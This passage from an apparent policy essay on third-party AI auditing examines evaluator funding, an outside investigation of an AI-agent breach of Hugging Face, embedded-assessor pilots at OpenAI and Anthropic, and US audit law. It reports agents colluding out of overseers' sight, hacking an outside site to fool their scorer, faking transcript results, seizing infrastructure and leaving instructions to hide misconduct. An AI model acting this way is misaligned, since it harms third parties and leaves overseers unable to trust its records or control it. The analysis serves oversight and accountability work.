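All these evaluators need access, even those who don't charge for their work. METR took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC, but it needed OpenAI's cooperation to do the work. For such an evaluator, *V* in the formula is the value of being let in again, which may be large for researchers whose reputation depends on seeing models that few other outsiders can. The evaluators who told the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful wanted to keep both their access and their contracts. Independent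 funding protects them only against losing the contracts. A right of access that doesn't depend on what their last report said would help protect their access, as would control over publication.

### Other ways to pay

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to contribute to a common fund that pays evaluators. Anthropic also favours pooled or government funding in the long term, a position it set out in its June 2026 policy proposals, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Brundage has also raised pooled industry funding as an option.

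The sums look manageable. If Anthropic put a tenth of its planned $1 billion into a fund, the fund would provide $20 million a year. That would pay for up to 20 AAL-2 audits a year, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that each costs $1 million or more.

The difficulty with a pooled fund is who controls it. In a voluntary fund with three equal contributors, any one of them could cut the budget by a third by leaving. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it needs a law. Whoever runs the fund also decides which evaluators stay in business, and the largest developers could use that power to shape the rules for their smaller competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Government funding is also risky, because a government that buys AI systems or wants faster development may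 prefer positive findings. As the worked example shows, a pool does little if each developer still chooses its own auditor.

A regulator could choose the auditor and fix the price, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. Setting the right price was hard even there. They estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000. Some auditors would therefore have earned more by taking the higher fee and inventing the readings if nobody had been checking.

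The cost of an AI audit varies widely with its depth, so one flat fee would be too low for some developers and too high for others. An hourly rate would fit better but would reward slow work. A developer might also cooperate less with an auditor it didn't choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

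**Audits paid for by insurers.** An insurer that would have to cover a developer's losses has a reason to want an accurate audit, and it can raise the premium if the auditor finds a problem. Some of this market already exists. The AI Underwriting Company and the professional body for American accountants offer a standard examination of a company's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

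However, an insurer cares about the losses it has to pay. If a policy covers up to $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion disaster, so it has little reason to pay to investigate the larger risk. Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests, but an insurer that wins an exclusion has no reason to audit. Where several insurers compete for a developer's business, the developer can look for the one with the least demanding auditor, much as sellers of mortgage bonds looked for a favorable rating.

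## The outside investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

METR's unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows which pressures an auditor still faces when it takes no fee. OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI, agents running on two of those models compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were involved, and said so publicly the next day.

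No law required OpenAI to let anyone investigate. California requires serious incidents to be reported, but Goyal and colleagues note that the requirement excludes what models do during an evaluation, so it did not apply. They call the inquiry that followed the only external investigation of the breach.

### Seven questions

OpenAI asked for the investigation itself, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on July 29. Three people did the work: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists the seven questions they could answer:

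1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI requested the seventh. The other six resemble questions that METR had just proposed for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR also wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI left out both topics, as well as whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

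OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded May, when agents first left messages for one another during training, and July 19, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their questions were about the agents, and none covered whether people at OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

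### How two days became six

The investigation was to last two days at OpenAI's offices, ending on July 31. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with part of the message board that the agents had improvised. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but the full message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

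On August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be more confident that they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to publish without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose this quicker option but invited them back on August 5 and 6 to resolve their questions.

During that second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts and invited the investigators back for August 15 and 16. This time they found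 the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more.

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion, so they were not a random sample. Wijk and colleagues addressed this by comparing the transcripts with a second record, the message board, although OpenAI had supplied that as well. The extra data also changed their findings. They did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, so a report based on the planned two days would have left this out.

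The outside investigators were never able to use the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this internal research model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done, but could not rerun it with a different task to see what would have made it stop.

In other respects, the investigators had generous access. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read the agents' reasoning in its original form. OpenAI also let them use its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the data for free, which would normally have cost about $400,000.

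### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of every transcript found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The inquiry also changed the public account of the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software worked so that they could fool it. As far as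 the investigators understood, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

This is more troubling for auditors than ordinary cheating, because the agents were studying their examiner and trying to change its evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked results for the agents' commands. The fakes the investigators noticed were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

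Some of what the report states comes from the investigators' own checks, and some rests on what OpenAI told them:

| Subject | What the investigators checked | What they took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | They counted and sorted the entries on the main board | The board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same system |
| Transcripts | They traced random messages back to the agents that wrote them | OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts |
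| The main model | It powered about 95% of the agents in the attack | OpenAI had not intended to release it |
| Timing | They reconstructed when each action happened, with a typical error of 12 seconds in their own test | The exact times of 20 actions, which they used as a further test |
| Deceiving people | They searched all the transcripts and found only rare, weak signs | OpenAI's own search, still unfinished, had found nothing notable |

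Even the middle column depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. Sol was also the other model used in the attack, where it powered about 5% of the agents. In its analysis, Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

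The investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, which is plainly true. They could have had another developer's model reread some of the transcripts as a check. That might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, but running an open-weight model on OpenAI's premises would have avoided this.

The finding about motive is fairly well supported, because it rests on extensive explicit reasoning and on large projects that make little sense if the agents only wanted answers. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on Sol detecting rare and possibly subtle passages.

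### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day the investigators published their 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

OpenAI's report covers much of what the outside inquiry left out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described it as a record of signals the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal system during an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that system. OpenAI took the system offline and rebuilt it, then resumed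 hacking tests on July 7. The report also describes how training had rewarded models for cheating and for probing off-limits systems.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, since it is the most damaging material in either report. But the public has only the company's account of it, and Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's more reassuring claims also lack independent confirmation. For example, it says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outside auditor could test that claim by running the system on the old transcripts. OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. But it describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, which makes the arrangement closer to a second-party audit than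 a third-party one.

The two reports disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think this was a lesser motive. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

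The reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while the investigators found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts. Checking this would require inspecting OpenAI's logging system, to which the investigators had no direct access.

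### What OpenAI could remove or change

The investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, but the report's first page states that it redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI later told Reuters that its standard practice is to remove confidential information and let evaluators say whether it made major redactions.

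Such a statement is useful because the investigators, who know what is missing, vouch for what remains. But it doesn't let readers check the investigators' reasoning. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators calculate that system resets erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the message board, then lower the estimate to between 3% and 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for lowering it, so readers can't check the new estimate, though little depends on it.

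OpenAI also commented on successive drafts between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Factual corrections from the people who run the systems are valuable. Changes to emphasis and tone can make a report less alarming without altering its findings, and they are harder to assess because outsiders can't compare the drafts.

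In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies.

An investigator who works for free still faces this pressure, which is the *V* of the earlier formula. But the motive is also partly public-spirited, because the public would learn less if a harsh report led every developer to refuse outside help after the next incident. An investigator could soften a report for this reason, and it would still mislead readers.

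Cotra wrote more bluntly on her own blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called the breach "a major warning shot" that might be the last one. The difference shows how much emphasis can matter, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's comments toned down the report, because people usually write more freely on their own blogs.

### A generous precedent or a controlled one

The case for praising OpenAI is strong. It let outsiders read more than a thousand private transcripts during its own investigation, when it could have published only its own report, and it twice invited them back after they told it that the data were inadequate. The resulting report contradicted the popular account of the motive and documented behaviour that embarrassed the company. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents.

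On a less favourable reading, OpenAI controlled almost every condition of the inquiry. It agreed the questions, set the dates, supplied the records and the software to read them, and decided which confidential details could appear. It could also have declined to invite the investigators back after their first critical draft. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators with privileged access know that "it comes at a cost".

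The evidence supports a favourable view of OpenAI's conduct once the inquiry had begun, but not of the arrangement itself. OpenAI's cooperation made the findings about the agents much better than they would have been after two days. But the same report would have been impossible if OpenAI had said no on August 12 instead of offering more data. The report is also not evidence that outsiders have cleared OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the warnings, because OpenAI had not let them investigate either.

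### What an accident board could have done

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent and publicly funded federal agency, investigates airliner crashes in the United States. The airline does not choose the investigators or decide what they may ask. Three of the board's legal powers would have made a difference in the Hugging Face investigation.

The first is the power to **secure evidence**. The board can inspect a crash site, take custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and have parts tested. By the time METR and Redwood arrived, OpenAI had locked away the main model and reinstalled compromised machines, which was necessary to contain the breach. A board with this power could have required OpenAI to preserve the model and run supervised tests on it. Those tests might have shown whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions, which was one of the questions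 the inquiry left out.

Even quick action would have left doubt about some of the evidence. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out. An investigative board would have faced the same doubt, because nobody knew before then that one was needed. Removing that doubt would have required records that the agents could not reach.

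The board can also compel testimony. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to METR and Redwood did so voluntarily and mostly discussed the agents and the data. A board could have summoned the responders who let the June test continue and the managers who allowed hacking tests to resume on July 7, and asked what they knew at the time.

Finally, the board can **publish** without the company's approval. Airlines and manufacturers can submit their own analysis, but they can't remove the board's conclusions. Trade secrets normally stay confidential, though the board may disclose them to protect public safety after hearing the owner's objections. The board doesn't need a company's invitation to investigate the next crash, so it has no reason to soften its report to get one.

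The transport board relies partly on the industry it investigates. It regularly asks the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline to lend technical experts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, and an AI board would need similar help from developers. The transport board also often takes a year or more to produce a final report, while METR and Redwood published four weeks after reaching their agreement. In a year, a developer might replace the model several times. An AI board could publish early findings within weeks, as the transport board often does, and continue investigating the slower questions about training and management.

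The National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes, but the Department of Transportation must formally reply to the recommendations it receives from the board. Nobody had to reply to METR and Redwood, and their terms left little room for recommendations anyway. OpenAI announced a long list of fixes in its own report, but the reviewers it names for them are an internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board.

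American law also keeps the transport board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. OpenAI had no comparable protection when it let the investigators in, and California's attorney general later sued it. A legislature that wanted candid evidence from developers would have to decide how much protection it could offer without excusing negligence.

An AI board would also need to find out about incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, and the July breach became public because Hugging Face, the victim, reported it. But when agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure on July 19, there was no outside victim to report it, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to describe it.

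## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. Less than three weeks after they published their report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies for much longer, with roughly an employee's access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. These embedded assessors will see more than most earlier testers did, but less than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

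### Short tests under confidential contracts

Outsiders used to test OpenAI's models mainly before launch. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among its outside testers. Assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as candidates for the final version.

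OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's work with outside assessors. Some testers received models without the usual safeguards, and some could read a model's raw reasoning. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and outside experts criticised the procedure. OpenAI published which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. It offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results.

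The same document includes excerpts from the contracts. Under one of them, a tester could publish research only with OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of any unreleased model and anything the tester discovered by using one. It also included the terms of the agreement, so a tester couldn't freely tell readers what it had agreed to.

Suppose a tester working under these terms found that an unreleased model lied about its work. The tester could submit a paper for approval once OpenAI released the model, but the finding would remain confidential if OpenAI only ever used the model internally. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

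Testing before release also comes too late for some problems. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to do the embedded work it was recommending, but the facts support its argument. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so no release would have prompted a test of it. Apollo did assess GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and lists that work under July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

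According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, many researchers think that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the breach. I'm less sure, because OpenAI's own staff noticed agents misusing an internal system in June and let the test continue. An embedded assessor who noticed the same thing would still have had to persuade someone to stop the test.

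### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on September 12 in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. Reuters reported that he wanted outside evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic later described the evaluators' access as "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff.

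Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, responded the same day. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

These phrases can be interpreted in different ways. Employees can usually ask a colleague a question or read an old discussion without explaining why, but they can't publish what they find. An assessor needs an employee's freedom to look around and an outsider's freedom to report. Companies can more easily grant one of these freedoms if they restrict the other, because an assessor who has seen little can't reveal many secrets.

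### Who controls the report

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September. By October it had more than 200 signatures, including Geoffrey Hinton's, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The signatories wanted evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also wrote that a frontier developer should not own or govern an evaluator, according to The Straits Times.

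In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators, according to one of them.

Both companies disputed this account, at least in part. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

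A company with a right of approval can block publication until the evaluator changes a conclusion, while one with a right of redaction can only remove confidential material. OpenAI's statement was therefore a real concession compared with the contract terms it had published in 2025. But a person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be information a reader needs to judge a model's risk. The method used to train a model, for example, may be both a trade secret and the reason the model misbehaves.

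### OpenAI's four pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in the words of OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. The terms vary considerably:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
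|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test four claims about whether models work against their developers | Judge OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Find misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Study models' internals during training to find and fix faults |
| Length | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Code, training data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety case documents | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software |
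| Contact with staff | Employees approved by OpenAI | Works on site, with a point of contact at OpenAI | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Pay | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | METR's policy is to refuse AI companies' money | Unclear |
| Outputs | Two public reports | A public report on released models, and a full version for a committee of OpenAI's foundation | Findings, after redaction | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

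**Apollo** will investigate subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it under human control. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

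According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users.

Clean records can support the third claim only for the models and periods that Apollo examines, which Apollo has to agree on with OpenAI. The fourth claim may be the hardest to support, since it concerns attempts that perhaps nobody has seen. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning also can't detect what the model leaves out, and Transluce's earlier experiment suggests that newer models leave out more.

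**Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce writes that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

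**METR** seems to have the most freedom to choose its questions. It will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, within the limits of that run and the agreed access. This is a clear improvement on the breach inquiry, in which the agreement with OpenAI fixed the questions. METR also expects to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

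**Goodfire**'s work is much less like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work closely resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count for much as evidence that an outsider has checked them. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A sale would have made Goodfire fail the letter's condition on ownership.

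### Redaction, attestation and delay

OpenAI's redaction right covers intellectual property and other non-public information. The company can ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

The ban on removing bad news is worth having, but it would be hard to enforce because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public, and much of what makes a developer look bad is also sensitive. If Apollo found that a reward formula encouraged a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could remove the formula from the report as a trade secret. The report would still state the conclusion and note that evidence was missing, but outside experts couldn't check whether the formula had that effect.

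Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, though its staff will have access to at least one. This is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms, because a model of this kind powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Testers under OpenAI's older contracts were in much the same position, since they couldn't freely publish what they had learned from unreleased models.

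A different rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if it can establish the facts independently or if OpenAI confirms them in a formal statement, called a company attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But when Apollo can't establish the facts itself, it needs confirmation from a company that may have an interest in denying them.

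Disputes between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which has a duty of oversight, will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's foundation, so nobody outside OpenAI settles the dispute.

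Transluce's announcement doesn't mention a cooling-off period, which would make assessors wait before working for a rival or for the developer itself. Reuters reported that the companies have discussed a narrower rule that would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, an assessor could still join a competitor as soon as a pilot ended.

The announcement also doesn't say how many days OpenAI has to review a report. Without a deadline, a slow review could delay a finding until customers had moved on to a newer model, even if OpenAI removed nothing. A finding about a model used only internally could be delayed indefinitely.

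### An employee with something to report

In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the list of approved contacts stops an Apollo assessor in a corridor. She says that a system for monitoring internal agents was broken for two weeks in October and that her manager kept the failure out of the incident log.

When an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, so Apollo could request an interview with her. But the request might identify her, and she might reasonably decide to say no more.

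Even if OpenAI approves the interview, Apollo can't publish her account on its own authority. It must also send any follow-up about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae. What the public learns depends on what happens next:

| What happens | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI attests to the failure | The failure, without any confidential details that OpenAI removes |
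| OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds proof in the records | The failure, again after redaction |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo finds no proof | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits the conclusions |
| The engineer says no more, and Apollo finds no proof | Nothing about the failure |

Proof could be hard to find. Apollo's access covers agreed models and periods, which might not include those two weeks in October. Apollo could ask for more access, but OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible. The manager also kept the failure out of the log, which would be the most obvious record of it.

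In the third case, readers would learn that something remained unconfirmed, but probably not what it was. An experienced reader might suspect a serious problem, while everyone else would see only a statement about the limits of the evidence.

Disclosure would also be slow. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability, and a monitoring failure would belong in the second. If the four months began in December, they would end in April, so even in the favourable case the public might not learn about the October failure until half a year after it happened.

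Her account would be even harder to publish if she had told Transluce about a failure in its tests of an internal-only model. Transluce could include her account in the version for the Safety and Security Committee but couldn't publish any results for that model.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, two months before OpenAI announced its pilots, but left most of the terms open. Faculty's work includes trying to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators "in the coming weeks", and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

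The access Anthropic describes is broader than any in OpenAI's pilots. If the engineer in the example worked at Anthropic, she should be able to talk to Faculty directly. If Anthropic's contracts match what it told Reuters, an evaluator that had worked with the company before could decide for itself what to publish about her story, but a new one would need Anthropic's approval.

Anthropic says it treats new firms differently because they are still learning how its models operate and building a working relationship with it. New firms may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft, without the power to block the report. The distinction also gives new evaluators a reason to please Anthropic, which presumably decides when they have earned more freedom. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic can veto the reports of an evaluator that it also pays, which is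 hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control".

METR could be a better test of Amodei's pledge. In September, Anthropic was discussing a trial of parts of embedded evaluation with METR and other organisations, which would use their own money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the company wants to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The findings alarmed some people, who called for new regulation, so an outside evaluator can evidently publish uncomfortable material about Anthropic. However, Boise State Public Radio discusses the assessment alongside earlier kinds of outside testing, and the assessment doesn't show what an embedded evaluator would be free to publish.

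### How far the pilots fall short

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to the limits on assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the scopes "very narrow" and said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell an assessor what it has missed. She also noted that no assessor has access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging software.

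Internal messages can show that engineers were worried about a problem that a manager's formal report describes as minor. Brundage and colleagues include internal messages about safety only at AAL-3, so it is not surprising that a first pilot left them out. Without them, though, assessors have much less than "employee-like access".

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach and is one of three safety employees the company later dismissed. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Apollo had asked for access equivalent to an employee's, including records that a developer might prefer to hide. According to TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off.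 An assessor needs the training data to know whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

The companies mainly worry that assessors will carry secrets to competitors. Both hope to go public at trillion-dollar valuations, so a leaked training method could be very expensive. Besides the limit on working for two developers at once, the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams, according to Reuters. That might prevent some leaks, but it would discourage staff from speaking openly.

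Limiting assessors to approved contacts seems a weak way to protect trade secrets. A researcher on OpenAI's list may know as many secrets as one who isn't. The company can brief approved staff on what not to discuss, which helps a little, but the list also lets it decide which employees an assessor hears from. OpenAI could protect its secrets equally well by letting assessors interview anyone under the same confidentiality agreement and checking the draft report for sensitive details.

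OpenAI also argues that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting small makes sense when nobody has done this before, and a six-week pilot may reveal practical problems that would ruin a larger one. But Altman made a specific promise in September without an agreed standard, and evaluators had already published their own conditions.

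Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. Both judgements seem right to me. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement presents the pilots as part of its obligations under the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's earlier commitment. The pilots could still lead to fuller access, and the follow-up that Transluce expects in early 2027 will be an early sign of whether they have.

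The pilots' reports were not yet out at the end of November. Transluce's six-week pilot should end in mid-January, and it has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. OpenAI's argument for starting small will look much stronger if it grants most of the requests. Even if it refuses the important ones, readers will know which questions Transluce wanted to ask.

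## United States audit laws and the White House accord

Transluce has to ask OpenAI for wider access because no American law yet gives an outside assessor a right to it. By November 2026, California and New York had passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety information. Illinois had passed one that will also require them to hire an auditor from 2028. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

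### The duty to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company looks for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

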